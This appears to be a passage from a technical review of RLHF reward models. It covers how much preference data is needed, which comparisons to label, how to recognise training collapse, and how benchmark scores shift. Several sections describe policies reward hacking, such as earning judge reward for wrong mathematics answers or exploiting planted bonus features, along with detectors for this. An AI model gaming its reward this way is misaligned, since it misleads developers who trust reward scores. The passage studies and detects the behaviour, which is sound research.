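Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whatever mix of model size and data produced that loss. If so, a larger reward model can make up for some missing comparisons, once there are enough for it to learn at all. Policy size seemed to matter less. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 billion and six billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from training because it started from better answers, but it did not overoptimise more.

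The threshold of 2,000 depends on the experimental setup. The labels came from a gold model and were always consistent with one another. Human labels are less consistent and would probably raise the threshold. The reward models were also small by current standards and built on GPT-3, so stronger pretrained models might lower it.

### A law for the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues supply the missing law for data. They ask how much gold reward any policy could gain from $M$ comparisons if its KL divergence from the starting policy may not exceed a budget $K$. In their model of independent, normally distributed gold rewards, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $p$ is the probability that an answer is a relevant reply to a given prompt. They prove that the gain $\Delta$ satisfies

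$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from data arises because the $M$ comparisons contain at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt at hand. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so the policy can at most find the best of those $2pM$. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. The limit from the KL budget has the same form. Picking the best of $N$ random samples from the starting policy gives a KL divergence of at most $\log N$, so a budget of $K$ allows a choice among roughly $e^K$ answers, and setting $N = e^K$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

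The table uses $p = 0.01$ as an illustration.

| Comparisons $M$ | KL budget the data can support | Upper limit on the gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 6,000 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| 60,000 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 4.2 |
| 3,000,000 | 11.0 | 4.7 |

Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, less than doubles the limit. Another tenfold increase in data raises it by only half a standard deviation. Real reward models will fall short of these limits, but Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons achieves the same kind of growth.

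The middle column matters most for preventing collapse. It gives the KL divergence at which the data are exhausted and more optimisation cannot raise the limit. Best-of-n reaches that point at about 34 samples with 600 comparisons, and at about 16,000 samples with 300,000 comparisons. The researchers conclude that the KL budget should grow in step with $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. In practice nobody knows $p$, so the bound shows how the budget should change as data accumulate, but not what it should be for a particular project.

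### Does the law hold for real reward models?

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 answers to each from a four-billion-parameter chat model, and had the gold model label 300 separate pairs per prompt. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. Each proxy then chose among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the largest average gain in gold reward across all values of $n$.

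For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$. The pattern was similar for the larger proxies. It also held when best-of-n was replaced with a reweighting of the same 8,192 answers that imitates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Drawing labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, to imitate inconsistent human judges, changed about a third of them. The fits then explained 95% to 96% of the variation and kept the same shape.

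The data strongly support very slow growth, but they support the square root less strongly because $\log M$ and $\sqrt{\log M}$ rise almost in proportion over this range. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well. With consistent labels, the square root had a small but statistically significant advantage for the two larger proxies. The choice between them would matter for extrapolating to 100 million comparisons, but hardly for deciding between 50,000 and 100,000.

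The results also bear on the threshold that Gao and colleagues found, because a modern pretrained model seems to learn something useful from its first 2,000 comparisons, at least when the labels are consistent. The fit for the smallest proxy used ten reward models, evenly spaced in $\sqrt{\log M}$, so about three were trained on fewer than 2,000 comparisons. If those three had performed equally badly, a straight line could have explained at most 98% of the variation, but the actual line explained 99.2%.

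However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of comparisons, because the numbers of prompts and training updates grew with it. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Each update used 600 comparisons, so training took one update on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest. Gao and colleagues had separated the number of updates from the amount of data, but this experiment has no comparable check. A developer therefore can't use the law to decide whether to label more answers to the same prompts or collect new prompts.

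The measured gains are also best cases, because the researchers picked the best $n$ for each reward model after seeing the gold rewards. A developer cannot do this, and will gain less if they optimise past the peak. More importantly, the researchers did not train a policy. Best-of-n and reweighting both choose among answers that the original model has already written, and the comparisons came from that same model. Reinforcement learning can move a policy towards answers that the original model would almost never give. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with trained policies and human preferences to future work.

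### Which comparisons are worth most?

In the bound, $M$ appears only in the product $pM$, so making each comparison relevant to a tenth as many prompts has the same effect on the bound as collecting a tenth as many comparisons. But the theoretical model treats relevance as a single number, so it cannot describe a dataset that covers one aspect of quality thoroughly and another hardly at all.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, work out the cost of such gaps. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Suppose that a developer can afford to label $n$ pairs and draws them from a distribution $D$ over all the available pairs. With enough data, the trained policy falls short of the best possible one by an amount that is, up to constants,

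$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big).$$

The matrix $\Sigma_D$ measures how much the compared answers differ in each direction of feature space, similar to the matrix in Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic score. The symbol $\dagger$ denotes a generalised inverse. The matrix $I$ measures how strongly the policy's choices depend on each direction. The trace sums each direction's importance to the policy divided by how well the comparisons cover that direction. A matching lower bound shows that no other method could improve on this rate using the same comparisons.

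Suppose two features matter equally, and each comparison tests one of them. If half the comparisons test each feature, the trace is $1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4$. If 99% test one feature and 1% test the other, it is $1/0.99 + 1/0.01 \approx 101$, so the lopsided dataset needs about 25 times as many comparisons for the same result. If no comparison tests the second feature, the guarantee fails however many comparisons there are.

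In Han and colleagues' simulations, pairs chosen to make the trace small did much better than pairs of the answers that the starting model gives most often, which are the ones users would see. Comparing those common answers did badly and hardly improved as the number of comparisons grew. Choosing pairs by the trace also helped with real language models. GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews from only 175 comparisons, and choosing them by the trace gave more reward for the same KL divergence. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on half of a public set of 160,800 comparisons, and a GPT-4.1 judge preferred its answers more often when that half was selected by the trace. Both experiments used DPO, which trains no separate reward model, so whether the same pairs would best protect one from exploitation is an open question.

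Han and colleagues' shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, whereas Aouad and colleagues' limit grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, because the two models make different assumptions about generalisation. If quality depends on a fixed set of features, every comparison helps to measure them, and the estimates soon become precise. If each answer's quality is a separate fact, a comparison gives information only about the two answers in it, and more data helps only by turning up rarer good answers. A shortfall proportional to $1/M$ would have shrunk by 99% between 600 and 60,000 comparisons, but the gains that Aouad and colleagues measured fit a curve that is still rising at 300,000. This suggests that real reward models generalise less well than a fixed set of features would allow.

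### Good test accuracy with poor coverage

A reward model can do well on an accuracy test and still train an agent badly. In *Argumentative Reward Learning*, Ward, Belardinelli and Toni (2022) generated 100 short random walks from random places in a maze, and a person watched pairs of them and said which was better. A reward model trained on 100 of these preferences predicted 79.8% of held-out preferences correctly, but an agent trained against it learned only to move downwards.

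This happened because the reward model had overfitted. A map of its scores showed that it gave high reward for moving down near the agent's starting position. It could still rank most pairs of random walks correctly, because the walks were scattered across the maze and few depended on that spot. But the agent started there every time, so the error was decisive.

Doubling the data to 200 preferences raised the accuracy to 89.6%, but the agent still ended up far from the goal. Its average distance was between 0.90 and 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.97 after 100 preferences and about 0.65 for an agent trained on the true reward. Even 4,115 preferences computed from the true reward lowered the distance only to 0.84, while 131 human preferences collected in rounds, as the agent improved, lowered it to about 0.75. Distance is a rough measure, since the way out of a dead end may lead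 away from the goal. A maze also has little in common with language. But the number of comparisons doesn't easily explain the difference between the last two results, because the less successful agent's reward model was trained on over 30 times as many.

### Mismatched reward models

Malik and colleagues found a similar gap between accuracy and usefulness in language models. They ran PPO with each of 17 of their reward models, always starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Before PPO, this model averaged 54.1 on nine standard tests. The next table groups the runs by how well the reward model matched the policy.

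| Reward model | Runs | Score on RewardBench 2 | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, comparisons include the PPO prompts' source | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on a Tulu model, comparisons from another source only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model, labels deliberately flipped | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |

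Among the nine well-matched reward models, accuracy made almost no difference to how good the policy was. The one that scored 49.8 on the benchmark produced a policy as good as the one that scored 68.7. Accuracy mattered only when it was very low: the reward model with the worst labels left the policy 16 points below its starting point. The three most accurate reward models overall produced hardly any improvement.

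The same three were the best of the 17 at best-of-16 selection. Malik and colleagues attribute the contrast to the mismatch between the reward model and the policy. Their results fit the earlier account of exploitation, since PPO moves further from the starting model than best-of-16 does and can reach answers on which the reward model's errors are larger. However, they did not look for those errors directly, and they report the best checkpoint from each run, which would hide any later collapse. Repeating the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty did not close the gap.

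A shortage of data alone cannot explain the Llama result. One of those three reward models learned from the same comparisons as several of the well-matched ones, yet its policy reached only 56.4. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share the same pretrained base and differ only in their later training. The comparisons leave many scores undetermined, and a network's earlier training seems to influence those scores. Three runs with one pair of model families are too few to establish a general rule, but they are a good reason not to choose a reward model for reinforcement learning by its benchmark score alone. The researchers recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of using the finished reward model.

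The effect of the prompts is less clear, because the other source also had fewer comparisons (80,000, against 270,000 in the set that matched the PPO prompts) and its answers came from different models. The smaller number alone is unlikely to explain the result, since it would lower the limit in the bound with $p = 0.01$ by about 7%, whereas the policy's improvement fell by roughly a third to a half. But the experiment can't separate the effect of unfamiliar prompts from that of unfamiliar answers. Reward models trained on both sources did as well as any, so adding the other comparisons to the matching ones did no harm.

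### On-policy and off-policy answers

*Chasing the Tail* varied the source of the answers and kept the prompts fixed. For each of 5,000 medical questions, two answers were collected, either from the policy to be trained, Qwen3-8B-Base, or from a much stronger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 labelled the better answer in each pair. One reward model was trained on the policy's own answers, one on Gemini's and one on both, and each was then used for reinforcement learning. The resulting policies were evaluated by how often GPT-4.1 preferred their answers to those of a stronger Qwen model, and by their scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark marked against expert-written criteria.

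| Answers in the comparisons | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 0.172 |
| The policy's own (on-policy) | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini's (off-policy) | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Comparisons of Gemini's answers were quite useful for training the reward model, but comparisons of the policy's own weaker answers were more useful. One likely reason is that nearly all of Gemini's answers were good. A reward model trained only on comparisons between good answers learns little about the mistakes a weak policy makes. McKinney and colleagues suspected the same problem when their reward models were trained mostly on examples of good running.

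Training the reward model on Gemini's answers as well as the policy's own raised the win rate by four points but did not change the HealthBench score. The researchers suspect that the additional data taught the reward model superficial features that appeal to GPT-4.1. This is plausible because GPT-4.1 both labeled the data and judged the win rate, and a reward model trained on twice as many labels would match GPT-4.1's preferences more closely, whether or not those preferences were sound. The comparison covers one domain, and the differences are small enough that repeated runs might change them.

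*Chasing the Tail* calculates that a reward model that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly can approach the ideal result at moderate KL divergences. But a policy rarely produces such answers before training, so a developer who samples from it will collect few comparisons between them. A stronger model produces them easily, but its answers differ from the policy's in style and typical faults. Using more comparisons may overcome this mismatch. *Chasing the Tail* notes that others have trained successful reward models on off-policy comparisons, using up to 20 million of them, which is 4,000 times as many as the paper had and more than most specialised fields could supply.

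### Too few prompts for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also needs enough prompts to train the policy on, separate from the preference data used to train the reward model. Even with a perfect reward, a policy trained repeatedly on the same few prompts can learn what earns reward on those prompts without improving on others.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed both problems in experiments at Google DeepMind. They trained a model on mathematics problems, with a smaller, fixed language model as the judge. The judge needed no comparisons, so the only data that could run short was the set of problems. When the reward instead came from checking the final answer against the known solution, the policy earned clearly more reward on its training problems than on held-out ones. The gap was much smaller with the judge. Using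 fewer training problems made this pattern more pronounced. The researchers do not know why the two kinds of reward differ.

Although the gap between training and held-out reward was small, the policy's answers to held-out problems became less accurate while the judge's rewards for them kept rising. The policy had learned ways to get high rewards for wrong answers, and these also worked on new problems. A shortage of prompts shows up as a gap between training and held-out reward, but errors in a judge or reward model can raise both.

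Adding new prompts, which need no labels, can stop a policy from memorising its training prompts, but it does not correct the reward model. That takes new comparisons, preferably between answers like those the policy is now writing.

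## How can collapse be recognised during training, and traced to the reward model?

A developer can watch the proxy reward at every training step, but in an overoptimised run it keeps rising even as the answers get worse. Outside experiments, there is no gold reward to compare it with. The developer therefore has to look for warnings in how far the policy has moved, what its answers look like, and how well they do on a held-out test.

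### The course of a failing run

In a typical failing run, the proxy reward and the KL divergence both rise, as they do in a successful run. Then the answers get longer or shorter, or start to resemble one another. Held-out quality usually falls later, and by the time the answers are obviously repetitive or empty, training is well past the best checkpoint.

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) gave an early description of this course in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Chinese chat model with ordinary PPO. The reward rose and the training losses settled, but neither human judges nor GPT-4 found a matching improvement in the answers. The policy had fallen into fixed patterns that the reward model scored highly, which the researchers call pattern collapse. Its KL divergence rose, its answers grew longer and their perplexity fell. Perplexity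 measures how uncertain the policy is about the text it writes, so a fall suggests that its answers have become formulaic.

The distribution of reward scores kept its shape while training was stable, but it also changed after the collapse, developing a long tail of unusual scores. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the best results come before that stage, so the tail is a late warning. Kwa and colleagues found no heavy tail in the scores of a model's ordinary answers. Both results can hold because a policy can produce a tail by learning to write answers that were once rare.

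KL divergence gives an earlier signal but is hard to interpret. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 3 to 10 as the healthy range and treats a sudden spike as the sign of trouble. Such limits don't transfer reliably between models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes runs in which the policy was rewarded for randomness instead of being penalised for its distance from a reference model. KL divergence grew steadily without an immediate collapse in the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely overoptimised at similar values. The divergence between each policy and the one just before it may be more useful, since it kept increasing in these runs, even in those that looked healthy early on.

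*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that answer length can change before quality falls, although its reward came from a program rather than a learned model. The program gave 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on a single geometry problem, and it learned to write the answer with no working. Its average answer shrank from 510.7 tokens to 45.7 over 58 steps, mostly within the first 20. After this drop in length, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 0.650 to 0.484. The researchers chose this problem as an example of a harmful one, so the run does not show that length always gives an early warning.

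The training reward, by contrast, did not distinguish models that had improved from models that had got worse. The same researchers trained separate copies of the model on each of ten hard problems, and in seven of these runs the reward reached at least 0.98. Those seven models scored between 48.0% and 71.4% on MATH-500, compared with 64.0% before training.

Answers grew longer in one of these collapses and shorter in the other, so a developer should watch for rapid change in either direction. But some change is normal. Zheng and colleagues saw similar early shifts in length and perplexity under every PPO variant they tried, including the stable ones, and suspect that the shifts reflect a bias in the reward model.

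### When does a run count as collapsed?

In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) define collapse by two conditions. Accuracy must stay at least 5% below its peak for 200 consecutive steps, and average reasoning length must fall below a threshold, such as 500 tokens on MATH-500. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems, with a bonus for short correct answers. The table shows two runs that differed only in their random seed. Its token counts cover the whole answer, not just the reasoning, so they can't be compared directly with the threshold.

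| Step | Stable run: accuracy | Stable run: tokens | Collapsed run: accuracy | Collapsed run: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 88.8% | 5,553 | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| 200 | 86.2% | 5,142 | 87.8% | 4,753 |
| 400 | 88.6% | 4,678 | 87.8% | 2,778 |
| 600 | 88.0% | 3,937 | 80.6% | 1,634 |
| 800 | 87.0% | 2,977 | 67.8% | 970 |
| 1,000 | 87.8% | 2,571 | 55.8% | 984 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% | 2,255 | 59.6% | 591 |

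Length changed first here too. By step 400, the collapsing run had halved the length of its answers with almost no loss of accuracy. But the stable run later reached a similar length, also with an accuracy of 87.8%, so a limit on length alone would have raised a false alarm. The speed of the change separates the two runs better. The collapsing run's answers shortened by about 2,000 tokens between steps 200 and 400, while the stable run's answers never shortened by as much as 1,000 tokens over 200 steps.

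Requiring a lasting fall makes sense because single readings are noisy. With 500 test problems, an accuracy of 88% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. But the definition can confirm a collapse only after 200 steps of damage, so it would exclude the geometry run, which lasted only 58 steps. It would also exclude the collapse that Zheng and colleagues saw, in which answers became longer. The definition also requires questions with known answers, which are unavailable for most of the tasks where developers need a learned reward model.

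*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking in open-ended tasks as earning reward by exploiting the reward's flaws. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model against a language-model judge that marked answers by written criteria. They planted a known flaw in the reward by adding a bonus of 0.5 to any answer with a chosen feature, such as praising itself or using particular words. The judge's score without the bonus served as the gold reward.

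They define the start of hacking as the first step where two smoothed measurements both pass their thresholds: the gap between the proxy and gold rewards, and the share of high-scoring answers that have the planted feature. Because any single threshold is arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. The policy exploited the flaw in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478.

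Exploitation started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. In the instruction-following runs, the policy exploited the earliest flaw at step 116. During the first 60 steps, the odds of seeing that flaw's feature were 1.09 times as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones. For the flaw exploited last, at step 478, the ratio was 0.53. This is probably because training first reinforces the feature as a by-product of real improvement. If so, the flaws that a policy exploits soonest are also the hardest to notice at first, because they look like quality.

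This definition marks the start of the problem rather than its aftermath, but it only works for a flaw that the experimenter knows about. A developer with an ordinary reward model can still apply part of it by regularly reading the highest-scoring answers and looking for features they share.

### Other causes of the same symptoms

A collapse can happen without any error in a learned reward model. Verma's (2026) book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* sorts failures by symptom for training in which a program checks the answers. If the reward rises while test scores fall, Verma looks first at the components of the reward and at what the policy is doing to earn it. If the reward stays at zero, Verma first checks whether it varies between answers and whether the program is reading them correctly. The direction of the training reward is therefore a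 useful first clue, since overoptimisation requires it to keep rising.

In **entropy collapse**, the policy puts too much probability on its preferred next tokens and stops sampling alternatives. A modest fall in entropy early in training is normal. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) reports that late in training, entropy drops abruptly, repetition spikes and test performance declines, while the reward stagnates. More and more updates also reach PPO's limits on changes in probability. The paper attributes this to the way PPO-style algorithms weight the tokens of successful answers, which makes the policy overfit tokens that are already likely.

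**Sparse rewards.** Many recent runs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards $r_i$. Each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

If all the answers fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If one of eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 times that of each success in a group where half succeed. A rare success is therefore strongly reinforced even if it was a lucky guess, which is what went wrong in the geometry run. Learned reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same score, so the advantages are rarely all zero. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in score, even when they are only noise.

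**Unstable optimiser settings.** Zheng and colleagues kept the reward model fixed and varied the details of PPO. Limiting the size of the rewards delayed pattern collapse, but only a penalty on KL divergence or entropy gave lasting stability. Their final recipe remained stable for 10,000 steps. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* also reports strong sensitivity to the learning rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists reward hacking as one possible cause of a sudden jump in KL divergence, along with an excessive learning rate, a single bad batch and a policy stuck on one template.

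**Length penalties.** Developers often add a term to the reward to make answers shorter. Lee and colleagues found that their model collapsed when the reward for wrong answers varied continuously with length, even with a weight of only 0.01. Training stayed largely stable when the penalty depended only on whether an answer passed a fixed length threshold. They argue that a continuous penalty steadily pushes the policy to stop reasoning. This explanation is doubtful for these runs, because the printed formula gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, the opposite of what they assume. It is still fairly clear that the runs collapsed, and they did so without a learned reward model.

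### Tests that separate the causes

The easiest test is to score the degenerate answers with the reward model. If they score no higher than the starting model's answers, an error in the reward model probably did not lead the policy to them. If they score much higher, the next step is to find out why. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces a case of overoptimisation to a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A developer can check for this by deleting the apologies and rescoring the answers.

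A comparison run should change only the reward model and keep the starting policy, prompts, algorithm and number of steps the same. Wang and colleagues did this by training control policies with the same judge but no bonus. In all six settings where hacking occurred, the hacked policy did worse than its control on a benchmark from the same field.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares policies trained against different learned reward models. With a standard reward model, the policies got worse late in training, as judged by GPT-4. With a reward model called InfoRM, this decline disappeared on helpfulness prompts and shrank on harmlessness prompts. Adding a KL penalty to the runs with the standard reward model also reduced the decline. The collapse therefore depended on both a flawed reward model and a policy free to exploit it.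 If replacing the reward model reduces collapse, that shows the reward model contributed, but not that it was the only cause.

Swapping the reward model can also unintentionally change the strength of the KL penalty. If one reward model's scores are spread twice as widely as another's, the same $\beta$ gives a KL penalty that is effectively half as strong. The developer should put the scores on a common scale first, or compare the policies at equal KL divergence.

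Showing that a reward model's flaws come from under-training requires an experiment that varies only the amount of training. Gao and colleagues did this for the number of comparisons, and Zheng and colleagues report an informal test of training time. Their reward model was about as accurate after 200 steps, or about a fifth of a pass through the data, as it was after a full pass, yet PPO gave unsatisfactory results with the 200-step model. So a reward model can need more training steps even when its accuracy has levelled off. The evidence is thin because they give no figures and also used the reward model to initialise the critic, the network that predicts future reward in PPO, although their other runs suggest that the critic's starting point matters little.

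**An independent reward model can help identify the cause.** If its scores fall while those of the reward model used in training rise, the policy is probably exploiting errors specific to the training reward model. The independent model must not be used in training the policy, and it should have a different base model and different training data, or it may share the other model's mistakes. If both scores rise, the result is inconclusive. Some of the reward-hacking policies that Wang and colleagues trained had almost no drop in score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which a language model compares answers. The researchers suspect that this model also favoured the habits the policies had learned.

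**Repeating a run with new seeds helps show whether its outcome was due to chance.** The two runs in the table had the same reward and settings, but only one collapsed, so a single run could have suggested either that this setup collapses or that it is stable. The same problem affects the comparison with length penalties on wrong answers. Lee and colleagues tested three penalty weights once each, and all three runs collapsed. If every run had an even chance of collapsing regardless of the penalty, all three would still collapse one time in eight. The researchers saw the same pattern in other reward designs, which makes coincidence less likely.

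Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, likewise found that the onset of reward hacking in coding tasks varies substantially between repeated runs, so they predict a distribution of onset steps instead of a single step. Comparing two reward models convincingly therefore takes several runs with each. If all four runs with one reward model collapse and none of the four with the other do, the probability of getting that split in that direction by chance is 1 in 70.

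### InfoRM as a detector

These tests require extra training runs or a trusted judge. Miao and colleagues propose a detector that can run during training, based on InfoRM's internal representation of each answer. An ordinary reward model can use anything in its input to predict people's choices. InfoRM must first compress the answer into a short list of numbers, and its training penalises information that does not help to predict the choice. (Its value as a remedy is a separate matter.)

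The detector first computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these lists for answers from the supervised model. For each answer from the policy, with list $s$, it then computes the squared Mahalanobis distance

$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu).$$

This measures how unusual the answer is, giving more weight to differences in directions where the supervised model's answers vary little. If those answers are normally distributed, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability that an ordinary answer would lie at least as far out. The detector flags an answer when this probability is below a cut-off such as 1%. The warning signal is the share of answers flagged, which should be about 1% for a healthy policy at that cut-off.

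Miao and colleagues tested the idea on four language models with seven or eight billion parameters and 15 datasets, including three main ones. GPT-4 labelled answers as hacked if they had known faults such as excessive caution, missing the point of the request, or repetition. The hacked answers were far from the supervised model's answers, while the normal ones were close. During training against a standard reward model, the share of flagged answers started low and then rose sharply. Simpler measures of distance did not separate the two groups clearly.

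The test is broad, but it depends heavily on GPT-4, which both labelled the hacked answers and judged overall quality. An exploit that GPT-4 did not recognise would have counted as a normal answer. The detector also measures difference from the supervised model rather than harm, so a policy that found a new and better way of answering could trigger it.

The detector does not work with every reward model. In a standard reward model's internal representation, unusual answers were not a reliable sign of reward hacking. A developer who trains a policy against a standard reward model can use the detector only by also training an InfoRM model and passing the policy's answers through it.

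## What happens to instruction-following scores?

Developers usually check a new policy on public benchmarks. Some instruction-following benchmarks use a language model to judge the answers, and others use a program to check whether the answers meet constraints stated in the prompt. Training against a flawed reward model can raise a policy's score with the judge while lowering its score with the program, so a developer who looks only at the judge's score can miss that the policy has become worse at meeting constraints.

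### Judges and programs

AlpacaEval is a set of 805 instructions. For each one, a strong language model compares the policy's answer with another model's answer and picks the better one. The score is the policy's win rate. Arena-Hard works similarly, with harder prompts. IFEval uses prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a ban on commas. Under its strict measure, an answer passes only if it meets every constraint in the prompt.

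Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue and wants at most 50 words and no bullet points. One answer gives the reason in two plain sentences totalling 38 words. Another runs to 140 words, with a heading, three bullet points and a remark about sunsets. A judge that favours thorough, well-organised answers may pick the longer one, even when it is given the request. A program that checks only the two constraints would fail the longer answer on both, but it would also pass 38 words of nonsense without bullet points.

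A win rate also depends on the opponent. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), the same 13-billion-parameter model scored 78.9% on the first version of AlpacaEval and 5.0% on the second, which compares the model's answers with those of a much stronger model. Win rates from different studies are therefore rarely comparable, but changes in win rate within one study are.

### Has anyone varied only the amount of reward data?

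The best evidence would come from training reward models on different numbers of comparisons, training a policy against each, and testing the policies on instruction following, mathematics and coding. No published study appears to have done this. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but measured only gold reward. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) varied the amount of reward data for mathematics but tested those reward models only with best-of-n. *GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) trained a reward model on 3,000 comparisons chosen from 80,000 and tested how well it predicted preferences. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models but reported a single average over nine tests.

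*Unpacking DPO and PPO* compares reward models trained on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 comparisons labeled by GPT-4, with reward models trained on a mixture of UltraFeedback and five other sources. The researchers trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters on each dataset, then used each reward model to train a 13-billion-parameter model with PPO.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | Coding average |
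|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5.0 | 46.0 | 45.1 |
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 26.1 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| 13B, mixture | 25.7 | 51.0 | 46.8 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 26.7 | 58.0 | 47.3 |
| 70B, mixture | 31.6 | 51.5 | 46.1 |

The larger data mixture raised the smaller reward model's score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained against it did slightly worse on all three measures. With the larger reward model, the mixture raised the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.9 points, to the highest of the four, and lowered its GSM8K score by 6.5. The mixture changed the sources of the comparisons as well as their number, and the researchers suspect that some of the added data was noisy, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of quantity. All four policies improved on their starting point, so none of these runs collapsed.

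*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) kept the human labels fixed and varied the reward model's pre-training. The method, POLAR, first trains a reward model to recognise whether two texts came from the same language model. This needs no human labels, so the researchers could generate 3.6 trillion training tokens from 184 models and intermediate checkpoints. The reward model then learns from 150,000 prompts, each with three answers that people ranked. During reinforcement learning, it scores the policy's answer by comparing it with a reference answer from a strong model such as GPT-4o.

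To separate the effects of the pretraining and the reference answers, the researchers trained one reward model without the pretraining and another without either. The table gives the results for reward models with seven billion parameters. The policy was InternLM3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Constraints and formats | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
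| None (starting policy) | 51.8 | 40.8 | 62.7 | 83.1 | 74.4 |
| Conventional | 53.4 | 51.7 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 76.7 |
| References, no pretraining | 57.9 | 55.0 | 68.3 | 83.8 | 79.0 |
| References and pretraining | 68.7 | 63.3 | 73.3 | 85.2 | 79.6 |

The column for constraints and formats averages FollowBench and FoFo. Both rely at least partly on a language model to grade the answers, so they are a less independent check than IFEval, which the study did not report. The mathematics column averages GSM8K and MATH-500, and the coding column averages HumanEval and MBPP, which run the policy's code against tests.

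Pretraining the reward model raised the policy's scores by five points on instruction following (constraints and formats), 1.4 in mathematics and 0.6 in coding. An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown this benefit, because the reward model predicted human preferences correctly 76.5% of the time without pretraining and 76.3% with it. Less thorough training of the reward model therefore hurt instruction following most, but it did not cause a collapse. Even without pretraining, the mathematics score ended where it started. All of these reward models learned from the same 150,000 ranked prompts, so the experiment can't show how few labels would be dangerous.

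### Higher AlpacaEval scores, worse formatting

The same study's results for existing conventional reward models are more worrying. Dou and colleagues ran PPO with five of these models on four policies and averaged the results over several random seeds. FoFo tests whether answers follow complex formatting rules. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | FoFo | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
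|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 23.7 | 42.3 | 37.0 | 71.3 | 51.8 |
| InternLM2-Reward-7B | 48.6 | 45.3 | 30.6 | 54.3 | 47.4 |
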